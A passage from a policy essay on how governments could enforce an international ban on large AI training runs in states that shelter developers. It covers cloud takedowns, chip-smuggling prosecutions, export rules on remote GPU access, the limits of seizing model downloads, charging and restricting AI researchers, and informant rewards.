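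A protecting state also considers what the other government offers or threatens. China arrested several hackers in 2015 under the threat of American sanctions, and it released Kovrig and Spavor when it got Meng back. Russia still presents cooperation as something it might trade. In December 2025 Oleg Khramov, a senior Russian security official, said that joint work against cyber criminals could resume if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). But since the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments have imposed many of the sanctions they could once have threatened. The concessions Russia wants most concern the war, and few of those governments would make them in exchange for a hacker.

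## Takedowns applied to AI training: computers, chips and cloud services

A government that shelters an offender can refuse to hand him over, but it has little control over what he buys and rents in other countries. In 2024 police were able to take down 34 servers used by the ransomware group LockBit without Russia's consent because none of them was in Russia. Someone training a prohibited AI system in a haven also needs goods and services from abroad, though not the same ones as a ransomware group needs.

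| Need | Ransomware group | Protected developer | What a court outside the haven can do to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | A few dozen ordinary machines, mostly rented abroad | Hundreds or thousands of AI chips working together, either rented abroad or owned at home | Cut off rented machines in a cooperating country, but not machines in the haven |
| Domains | Web addresses for the leak site and negotiations | None for training, perhaps one for selling access or offering downloads | Seize some addresses, with no effect on training |
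| Victims or customers | Victims abroad, who supply nearly all the income | Possibly none abroad, if investors or the state pay | Forbid its own residents to buy |
| Partners | Affiliates in many countries | Engineers and suppliers, many of them inside the haven | Act against those within its reach |
| Payments | Cryptocurrency that exchanges turn into cash | Money for chips, rent and salaries | Freeze what passes through foreign banks and exchanges |
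| Chips | Nothing special | Advanced chips from a few foreign companies | Stop a shipment before it arrives |
| Spare parts | Available in any computer shop | Replacement chips, memory and network equipment | Stop a shipment before it arrives |
| Software | Mostly its own | Mostly free programs that anyone can download | Stop updates and support, but not erase copies |
| Electricity | Very little | More than a megawatt for 1,000 H100s | Nothing, if the power comes from the local grid |

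A ransomware group has to find new victims every week, nearly all of them abroad, but a developer who already has chips, electricity and staff can finish a training run without dealing with anyone outside the haven. Police therefore have to act before the chips arrive, unless the developer is renting computing power from abroad.

### Cutting off a developer who rents

Many companies that train AI models rent the chips from a cloud provider. Suppose a developer in a haven rents 1,000 H100s in a data centre in Ireland, and Ireland has joined the ban. An Irish court can order the provider to close the account, which stops the training run within minutes. The provider knows which machines each customer is using, so police don't have to search for them as they had to search for Hive's hidden servers.

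The developer may not lose all its work, because engineers regularly save checkpoints during a training run. A checkpoint is a copy of the unfinished weights, saved so that a fault does not force them to start again. If the developer has downloaded a recent checkpoint, it can resume training once it finds enough chips elsewhere. But if the only copies are in Ireland, police can seize them.

Someone has to notice a training run before it can be shut down. A cloud provider knows the name and payment details a customer has given, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. From the number of chips and the time, it can work out the largest run the customer could have carried out, but not whether the customer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or ran a finished model for the public. Providers don't normally read their customers' code or data, but they could ask for an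 explanation when someone uses a thousand chips for a month.

The name on the account may also be false or belong to a front company. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls on AI chips, proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

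Later US rules deal mainly with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the conditions for selling certain chips there. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale. The Chinese buyer must vet its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also identify the intended remote users in certain countries.

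These conditions did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, quotes Senator Tim Scott on reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) had already announced a rule in mid-November, meant to stop companies from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to import.

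*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Since November 19, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that a data centre already has, if it later starts using them in this way. Data centres that were already providing this much computing have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", a threat that should matter to any provider that hopes to buy more American chips.

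The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Running at half speed, 750 H100s would need about a month to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit a training run. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for a prohibited run without anyone needing a licence, provided the data centre had no other large Chinese customers.

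This gap is unsurprising because the government designed the rule to limit China's access to computing, not to enforce a ban on training. The rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters, not on what it trains, so a developer from a haven under no American arms embargo could rent any number of chips. To enforce a ban, every country with enough chips to rent would need to make providers report very large training runs by any customer.

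### A data centre inside the haven

A developer can avoid all this by building its own data centre at home. No foreign court can then shut down the machines, and foreign police can only try to stop chips and spare parts from getting there. Several recent American prosecutions of people accused of smuggling AI chips to China give some idea of how well this works. The cases concern export controls, and many of the allegations have yet to reach trial.

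The biggest case involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment, unsealed in March 2026, against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors say the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. They say at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

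The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of them for a Commerce Department visit, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers from one box to another.

The most serious charge, conspiring to violate export controls, carries up to 20 years in prison. Police arrested Liaw and Sun, but Chang was still a fugitive when the charges became public. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Fortune (2026).

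At 2025 prices, the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks were worth about as much as 16,000 H100s. Prosecutors unsealed the charges ten months later. By then, a buyer could have finished several training runs above the prohibited level.

In October 2026 police arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in California. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China by using false paperwork and shipping them through other countries. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui allegedly sold the servers to the Chinese government.

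Investigators stopped more of the chips in a Texas case. Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and newer H200s, according to the Department of Justice. Authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash. But prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips still reached China, the local news site Covering Katy reports. That amount would buy more than a thousand H100s.

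Smaller shipments can matter too. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with using a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to buy chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company had never sold any property, according to the Department of Justice. Its first two shipments allegedly delivered 400 A100s, and the authorities disrupted the next two, Fortune (2025) reports. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, about a third as fast as the H100. Running at half speed, 400 of them would take about six months to reach the prohibited level.

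One group accused of trying to smuggle AI chips seems to have obtained none. Prosecutors say that three people, Zheng, Kelly and English, tried from May 2023 to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, while claiming that the buyers were companies in Thailand. The Daily Signal, an American news site, reports that the purchases had failed by February 2024 and that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off investigators. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

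Supermicro appears in both the most and the least successful schemes. It reported outsiders who placed a suspicious order, but its checks apparently failed when one of its own founders was helping the buyer. Liaw, Lui and Hsu were also easier for police to reach than hackers in Russia, because all three lived in the United States. A developer in a haven needs someone abroad to get the chips, and that person is often easier to arrest than the developer.

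### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

We cannot tell from these cases what share of smuggled chips the authorities stop, because nobody knows how many get through unnoticed. Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling on December 3, 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips," he said (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

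Jensen Huang did not say how many chips had been diverted. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026), of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, calls Huang's answers about this evasive. He considers the number the most important thing the hearings could have established.

Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire, citing *The New York Times*, writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. Three weeks before the transfer, the United States had banned sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars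 and bought chips worth billions. Its suppliers needed no licence to sell to it because it was a Singapore company on paper.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also describes Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia has developed to help detect smuggling, but concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

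Five days after the hearing, prosecutors connected Megaspeed with the Supermicro case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against another man, Shuwei Shao. It alleges that he, Liaw and Chang conspired to send servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers.

If the allegations are true, the weak point was that American companies could sell chips freely to Singapore and had to take a buyer's word about where the chips would end up. The November rule now requires a licence for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some buyers with American headquarters. McGuire welcomes the rule but points out that Chinese companies operating inside the United States can still buy AI chips there without a licence.

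Stricter licensing would make it harder for a protected developer to assemble a large data centre or to replace its chips when better ones come out. It would have much less effect on a developer that already has its chips. Some chips will fail during a long training run, but a developer with 1,000 can continue on 950, and it can buy spares at the start. Smuggling in a few dozen replacements is also easier than smuggling in several thousand servers.

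### Why seizing a download site does not recall a model

A finished training run produces a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Copying it over a connection of ten gigabits a second takes less than 15 minutes. If the developer puts the file on a public website, police can seize the domain or have the hosting company remove the file, but everyone who has already downloaded it still has the whole model.

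Many criminal services stop working when police seize their servers. A ransomware group's affiliates need its control panel to negotiate, and the infected computers in a botnet need a server to send them instructions. But the owner of a downloaded model can run it without an internet connection, change it, and pass it on to others, who can put it on a new website the same day. Taking down a website that hosts the model leaves these copies in place, just as BlackCat still had its leak site's keys after the FBI copied them.

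A seizure can still help in the first hours, when few people have the file. It also deters people who would use a model if it were easy to find but won't search obscure forums for it. It will rarely stop the people police worry about most, who have the strongest reason to download the file early and keep it.

Police might have more success against people who run the model on rented machines. A cloud provider can refuse to host a known prohibited model, though it may not recognise one that a customer has altered or encrypted. But a user might not need to rent. The weights of this model would fill the memory of 13 H100s, and in practice a user would probably want 16. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so someone could run a copy at home without breaking that limit.

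The developer may prefer to keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, which gives a foreign court more to act on. The court can seize a .com address, order local internet companies to block the service, and stop banks from handling payments. These measures could cost the developer a lot of money, as sanctions did for LockBit's victims and partners. They would not remove the model from the developer's own computers, and a developer funded by its government may not need foreign customers.

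American export law has also become less useful here. A January 2025 rule created a separate category for the weights of certain AI models, but four months later the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule abolished the category, according to Morrison Foerster. Prosecutors who wanted a website to remove a prohibited model would need another legal ground, such as the ban itself.

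### Police operations and attacks on a state

Police already hack criminals' servers, so in theory they might also remotely disable a data centre in a haven. Even if this were technically possible, it would be a different kind of act from the takedowns of Hive and LockBit.

Police seized those groups' servers in countries that had agreed to help. When agents hack a machine on Tor, they can argue that they could not know which country to ask for consent. They could not argue this about a large data centre, whose building and grid connection are known. An agent who disabled it would knowingly be exercising state power on foreign territory without consent, which the *Lotus* judgment prohibits. A US warrant might make the operation lawful in the United States, but not under international law.

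The haven would also have more reason to respond. Russia lost nothing of its own when Dutch police unplugged a LockBit server in the Netherlands, but a data centre full of AI chips may belong to the protecting state or one of its most important companies, and hospitals, banks or the army may use the same building. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another and recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack. Governments disagree about when an operation against computers counts as force, but many consider how much damage it does and whether it stops essential services. Destroying thousands of chips would look more like sabotage than a police search, and if the haven treated it as an armed attack, it could claim a right to respond with military force.

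The attacking state could argue that its takedown was a lawful countermeasure. Countermeasures are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, but that a state may take when another state's breach of international law has injured it. But a haven that never joined a treaty banning the training has not broken it, so the attacking state would have to show that the haven had violated some other duty, such as the duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other countries. That would be difficult while the model was unfinished and had harmed nobody.

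International law also has a narrow exception for necessity, when an act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. People who believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that superintelligence could kill everyone would say that this is such a case. The haven would presumably deny that the danger was real or imminent, and no court could easily settle the question before the training run ended.

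A police force could not decide on its own to act on that argument, whatever its merits. An operation that might start a war is a matter for a country's political leaders and armed forces, who would have to consider whether the haven had nuclear weapons, what its allies would do, and how well their own data centres could withstand the same kind of operation.

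## Charges, rewards and arrests applied to AI researchers

A prohibited training run needs skilled people as well as chips. Even if police cannot shut down a data centre in a haven, they may be able to arrest one of its engineers at a foreign airport or persuade another to reveal what the company is doing. But training a large AI model is not a crime, so police cannot arrest anyone for it.

### What prosecutors could charge today

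Until that changes, prosecutors have to find some other offence connected with the training. The obvious one is a breach of export controls, as in the chip-smuggling cases, but that charge mostly applies to the people who buy and ship the chips. An engineer who joins the company after the chips arrive may have had no part in the breach.

American export law also covers knowledge. Scher and colleagues cite the "deemed exports" rule, under which a company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner even inside the United States. They also cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions. These laws might stop an American laboratory from teaching its methods to a haven's engineers, but they would not stop engineers who learned from published papers.

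If the United States imposed sanctions on the developer, an American who took a job there would usually be breaking the law, but a foreign colleague generally would not be unless he involved an American bank or company. Prosecutors could also charge staff who stole code or model weights from a foreign rival. But a company that used chips made in its own country and wrote its own software might have committed none of these offences.

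Relying on a substitute offence also makes extradition harder. Dual criminality requires the arresting country to have a similar law, and many countries do not restrict the sale of AI chips. Prosecutors can sometimes choose a charge that more countries recognise, as they did in asking Canada to extradite Meng Wanzhou for deceiving banks.

Many states would have to outlaw the training itself for extradition on that charge to work. If 40 did so, an engineer could still visit any other country without fear of being extradited for it. He could also safely visit a state that punished illegal training only with a fine, because the offence would not meet the European Convention on Extradition's test of seriousness.

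### What the draft agreement would outlaw

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make some AI training a crime, at least among its members. Members would have to ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and stop anyone from using more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. Without the second limit, a developer could improve one of the many powerful models whose weights are already public instead of starting from scratch.

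Members would also restrict some research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and faster AI chips. An international technical body would classify each topic as either controlled, meaning researchers could study it under supervision, or prohibited. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

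Each member would pass its own laws and set its own penalties, which must be proportionate but severe enough to deter. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest members might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Even if they did, the International Criminal Court could usually try a haven's citizens for work they did at home only if the haven had joined the court or the UN Security Council referred the case.

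None of the draft's fifteen articles covers extradition. The 1970 convention against aircraft hijacking offers a model. Its members must make hijacking a serious crime, and if they find a hijacker on their territory, they must either extradite him or send the case to their own prosecutors. A similar clause would reduce the number of countries where a travelling engineer is safe from extradition or prosecution.

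The draft also says that any unauthorised training above the limits "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. Governments might accept this presumption among themselves because they want to act quickly, but it would cause trouble in a criminal court, where prosecutors are normally expected to prove what a defendant intended. It would be simpler to make it a crime to knowingly exceed the limit, whatever the purpose.

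Members would start by refusing to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to states outside the agreement. They could then restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the Security Council. The draft allows them, as a last resort, to sabotage AI projects by hacking, seize chips or attack data centres. It neither mentions nor rules out criminal charges against individuals.

Visa bans would interfere with travel arrests, because Italian police cannot arrest an engineer in Rome if Italy has refused him a visa. Members would have to choose between barring him and letting him in to arrest him.

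### How many people have the skills

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced AI research. The contributors named in announcements and technical reports for six leading models total 2,708, ranging from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff.

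The number of people who are hard to replace may be much smaller. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a leading model with an enormous computing budget. A ransomware group can advertise for new affiliates, but a company that lost 30 of these people would struggle to replace them.

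A prohibited training run may not need such rare experts, however. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about three times the prohibited amount of computation, lists 199 authors. The model's methods are public, so a new team would not have to invent them. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and AI systems can now do more of the programming than they could when DeepSeek trained that model. The shortage of experts would therefore be a bigger problem for a developer trying to surpass the best existing models than for one repeating older work.

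### Charges against people with careers abroad

An indictment can harm a ransomware leader by revealing his name, but most AI researchers already publish under their own names. A charge would harm them by disrupting their plans. A researcher might lose a visiting post in London, a co-author in Toronto and the chance to see a daughter studying in Boston, while a criminal who has always expected to stay in Russia has less to lose.

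Researchers can also leave more easily, because someone who can train a large model can usually find well-paid legal work, perhaps on one of the uses of AI that the draft would still allow. The threat of charges might therefore work best on people who have not yet joined a prohibited project. No one has tested this, and the threat may fail if the project pays very well, the researcher thinks the danger is imaginary, or his government treats him as a national hero.

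In many countries it is a crime to conspire to commit an offence, so prosecutors could charge people who had agreed to start a prohibited training run and begun to prepare for it, even if the run had not started. They would still need evidence they could use in court, and most of it would be inside the haven.

A public charge gives an accused researcher, like an accused hacker, a reason to stay in the haven. Prosecutors could weaken that reason by promising to drop the charges against anyone who leaves before the run ends and tells them what he knows.

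Arresting one engineer would rarely stop a training run, since his colleagues could continue without him. The arrest might still give investigators his laptop and his testimony. But they can arrest him only if the haven lets him travel abroad.

### China's travel rules for AI staff

A haven could keep its AI researchers out of reach of arrest abroad by adopting travel rules like those China applies to its own. China is not such a haven, and under the draft agreement it would lead alongside the United States.

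In early 2025 Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025), in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials worried travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced. They also worried that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as they thought it had done with Meng Wanzhou. Executives who did travel had to report their plans before leaving and tell the authorities whom they had met when they returned. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February.

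A year later, in March 2026, Chinese officials summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two founders of the AI company Manus, to a meeting in Beijing and then forbade them to leave the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The American company Meta had bought Manus for $2 billion, and officials questioned the founders about possible breaches of foreign investment rules. Both men were based in Singapore, so the exit ban could apply to them only because they came to China when summoned.

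By May, some founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, though it is unclear how officials choose them. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that China had long held the passports of some academics and public employees but had not previously extended such controls to private AI companies.

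Wider rules that took effect on September 15 let China stop citizens from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security" or if they have broken rules on exporting technology, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). China can also bar someone who breaks the law abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only when China applies them.

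Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

Such rules protect researchers from arrest. Suppose an engineer makes four foreign trips a year, each with a 5% risk of arrest. His chance of arrest during the year is about 19%. If officials approve only one trip, to a friendly country, it falls to 0.5%. Unlike a hacker, he does not have to work out which countries are dangerous or guess whether he has been indicted under seal.

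The same rules confine him at least as effectively as a foreign warrant would. He has already lost the conferences and the job in London, so he has little more to lose from a foreign charge. There is therefore much less reason to expect researchers to fear charges more than hackers do.

They also make it harder for him to defect. He cannot ask for asylum abroad if he is not allowed to travel, and if he does get permission, his family may have to stay behind. Reports on whom he met would help officials find out whether he had spoken to a foreign government.

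The rules can also harm the haven. Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious young researchers may emigrate early in their careers, before the rules apply to them. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, said "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. States that supported a ban could offer young researchers visas and jobs, drawing skilled people away from a haven without arresting anyone. Scher and colleagues mention an American precedent, a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union who had worked on weapons and other advanced technology.

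### Paying people who report smuggled chips

The United States may soon pay people who report chip smuggling. The Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). A House committee had approved its own version in April, according to US Congress' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), but the full House had not voted on it as of June.

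Under the Senate's text (Congressional Record, 2026), a person whose information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30% of the money the government collected. People who reported together would share the award equally. Foreigners could apply, but people under American financial sanctions or on certain export blacklists could not. An engineer at a blacklisted Chinese company might still qualify, as long as he was not on a list himself.

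Informants could report anonymously, though the government could require their names before paying them. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, open an investigation. The bill neither expressly excludes people who took part in the smuggling nor promises them immunity. It generally denies awards to compliance staff and internal auditors for what they learn in their jobs, unless they first report it internally and wait 120 days, or have reason to fear serious financial harm or a cover-up.

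The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an American AI policy think tank, argues that export enforcement is weak and that the programme would probably pay for itself. It would follow a scheme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, which IAPS says has helped produce over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. But many companies that break American securities law have money in the United States, which makes fines easier to collect.

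The same condition would limit the chip rewards. Suppose the government fined a Malaysian distributor $20 million and collected $5 million before the company went bankrupt. The informant would get between $500,000 and $1.5 million, a large sum for a warehouse manager in Penang. But if the government fined an AI company in a haven and the company refused to pay, the informant would get nothing.

The bill is therefore better suited to catching sellers and middlemen than developers. It may also be too slow. Officials would have 60 days for their first review, but prosecutors in the Supermicro case say that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks.

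The bill also does little to protect informants outside the United States. If an American company fired an employee for reporting, he could sue for his job and double back pay. But a worker in Shenzhen could not realistically enforce an American judgment against his employer, and the bill offers informants no visa or help with moving abroad.

### Informants inside a secret training project

None of this would reward someone for reporting a training run that used legally bought chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect such a person but does not promise payment. Members would have to keep his identity secret, treat any confidentiality agreement with his employer as void, and offer him and his family asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues think payment might encourage more people to come forward, but that governments might see it as paying citizens to betray their country.

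The ban on retaliation would bind only members, so the offer of asylum would matter most in a haven. Scher and colleagues note that existing refugee law may not cover people who face persecution for reporting AI work, and that states might need to amend it.

An informant is useful mainly when the project is secret, because foreign governments already know about training that the haven openly defends. If the haven denies that the data centre exists, a photograph or an electricity bill from a technician could persuade other states to cut off its supplies. The informant need not be a leading researcher, since electricians and cooling engineers also know where the machines are.

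A large project has trouble keeping a secret because one informant is enough. The risk adds up across people, as a traveller's risk of arrest does across trips. If 150 people know about the project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is about a 78% chance that at least one will. If fear of punishment cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 14%. These figures are invented, and colleagues who watch one another do not act independently, but the example shows why both sides would care about small changes in willingness to talk. A reward and a safe route abroad would raise each person's chance of reporting, while exit bans and controls on families would lower it.

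Governments could avoid the weakness of the chip bill by paying for verified information whether or not anyone is fined or arrested. They would have to check the information carefully, since a large reward also attracts people with forged documents.

### Objections to punishing research

Many scientists would object to sending people to prison for research, especially for sharing ideas. American courts have never settled how far the government can restrict such work. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

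Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computation alone would not last, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. Someone with 16 H100s could train it in about three days without having to report it.

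This is a good argument for slowing some research, but it does not show that prison is the best way. A government could criminalize only large training runs and discourage prohibited research by refusing to fund or publish it. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication. They also cite the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

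Training runs are also easier to define in law than research. Using a thousand chips for three weeks is clearly deliberate, whereas a researcher may not know whether a new idea is on the prohibited list. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits on research or training immediately for up to 30 days, so an experiment could become illegal from one day to the next. Courts could reasonably require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew about the change.

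Travel arrests may also be unfair to junior staff. The director who orders a prohibited training run can stay at home, while a young programmer who maintained its database could be arrested on a trip to Spain. If the haven controls his passport and his job, he may not have been free to refuse the work. Prosecutors could charge only the people who approved or led the training, but they are probably the least likely to travel.

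Governments might also use the charges for political ends. A state that wanted to hold back a rival's AI industry could accuse the rival's best engineers of planning a prohibited run, and the rival could arrest foreign engineers in return. The Chinese warnings of 2025 show that officials already fear this kind of arrest. Courts and Interpol offer some protection, because they can refuse political cases.

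As another safeguard, the members could require the technical body to confirm that a prohibited run had taken place, or was about to, before anyone sought an arrest abroad. But the draft lets the United States and China each veto that body's decisions, so either could protect its own companies, while engineers from smaller countries would have no such protection.

Some people would worry more about the surveillance that a ban requires. Under the draft, officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside their organisations. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. This argument will not persuade people who doubt that anyone is close to building one, and it does not address the narrower worry that an authoritarian member could use its list of AI researchers to watch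 or punish them for other reasons. The draft lets a researcher's own government sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct, but that would do little to reassure a researcher who fears that government.

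## How much delay the tools could cause

If police outside the haven take away some of a developer's engineers, chips or rented machines, a prohibited training run will take longer. A developer who stays in the haven can keep trying, so whether the delay is enough depends on what the ban is for.

### Fewer attacks and one completed run

Suppose ten developers in safe havens each have an independent 20% chance of completing a dangerous AI system in a given year. On average, two will succeed. If foreign police halve each developer's chance, the average falls to one. With ransomware, police could fairly call that halving the problem. But the chance that at least one developer succeeds in a given year falls only from 89% to 65%, and at the lower rate it reaches 96% over three years.

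The first success matters so much because nobody can reliably undo it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that even a developer who deleted every copy of the weights could not prove it to other governments. Those governments would then have to watch small groups of chips able to run the model, as well as large data centres.

A breach of the ban would not always be a disaster. Several existing models already exceed the limit in the draft agreement, and Barnett, who helped to write the draft, does not consider today's systems catastrophically dangerous. The limit is low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take. The harder task is to prevent the first dangerous system, and a tool's value for that depends on how many months it adds before someone completes the system. Extra months help if governments use them, for example to persuade the haven to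 join the ban. A delay of six weeks, about as long as the 2022 booter seizures held down attacks, would rarely be enough for that.

### A developer with a tenth of the chips

Imagine a developer who has a tenth of the chips needed to train a certain system in three months, and who cannot get any more. The developer can wait for better training methods, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If they cut the requirement to a third each year, the chips will be sufficient after

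*log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years,*

or about 25 months. More generally, if the developer needs *G* times as many chips as it has, and methods improve by a factor of *r* each year, the wait is log(*G*) / log(*r*) years.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the gap, even large seizures add limited time. If police permanently took half of the developer's chips, the gap would grow from tenfold to twentyfold, which at the threefold rate would add less than eight months. Taking half of the remaining chips would add the same again.

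The developer could also finish sooner by waiting for only part of the gap to close. Starting at once on too few chips would take 30 months, and waiting 25 months before a three-month run would take 28. If the developer instead waits 11 months, better methods will have cut the 30 months of work to about 11, so the system will be ready after about 22.

This example shows how the factors interact. It is not a forecast, and the rest of it uses the simpler figure of 25 months.

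### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues also use, comes from a 2024 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. It is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Ho wrote in February 2026, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold.

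Other recent estimates are both higher and lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four of them into a rate of about 2.5 times a year, although the main one measures the cost of running models rather than training them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft agreement, looks at how quickly later models match an existing ability.

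| Yearly improvement | Basis | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Low end of Tadepalli's range | 5.7 years |
| 2.5 times | Tadepalli's central estimate | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | Ho's guess in 2026 | 1 year |
| 60 times | MIRI's estimate for catching up | 7 months |

A developer can catch up faster by training a small model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI mentions an early case in which the smaller model kept 97% of the larger one's ability with 3% of the computation. Distillation doesn't help a developer build a system more capable than any that exists, so a shortage of chips would probably delay a new kind of system longer than a copy of an old one.

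### What a shortage of chips does to research

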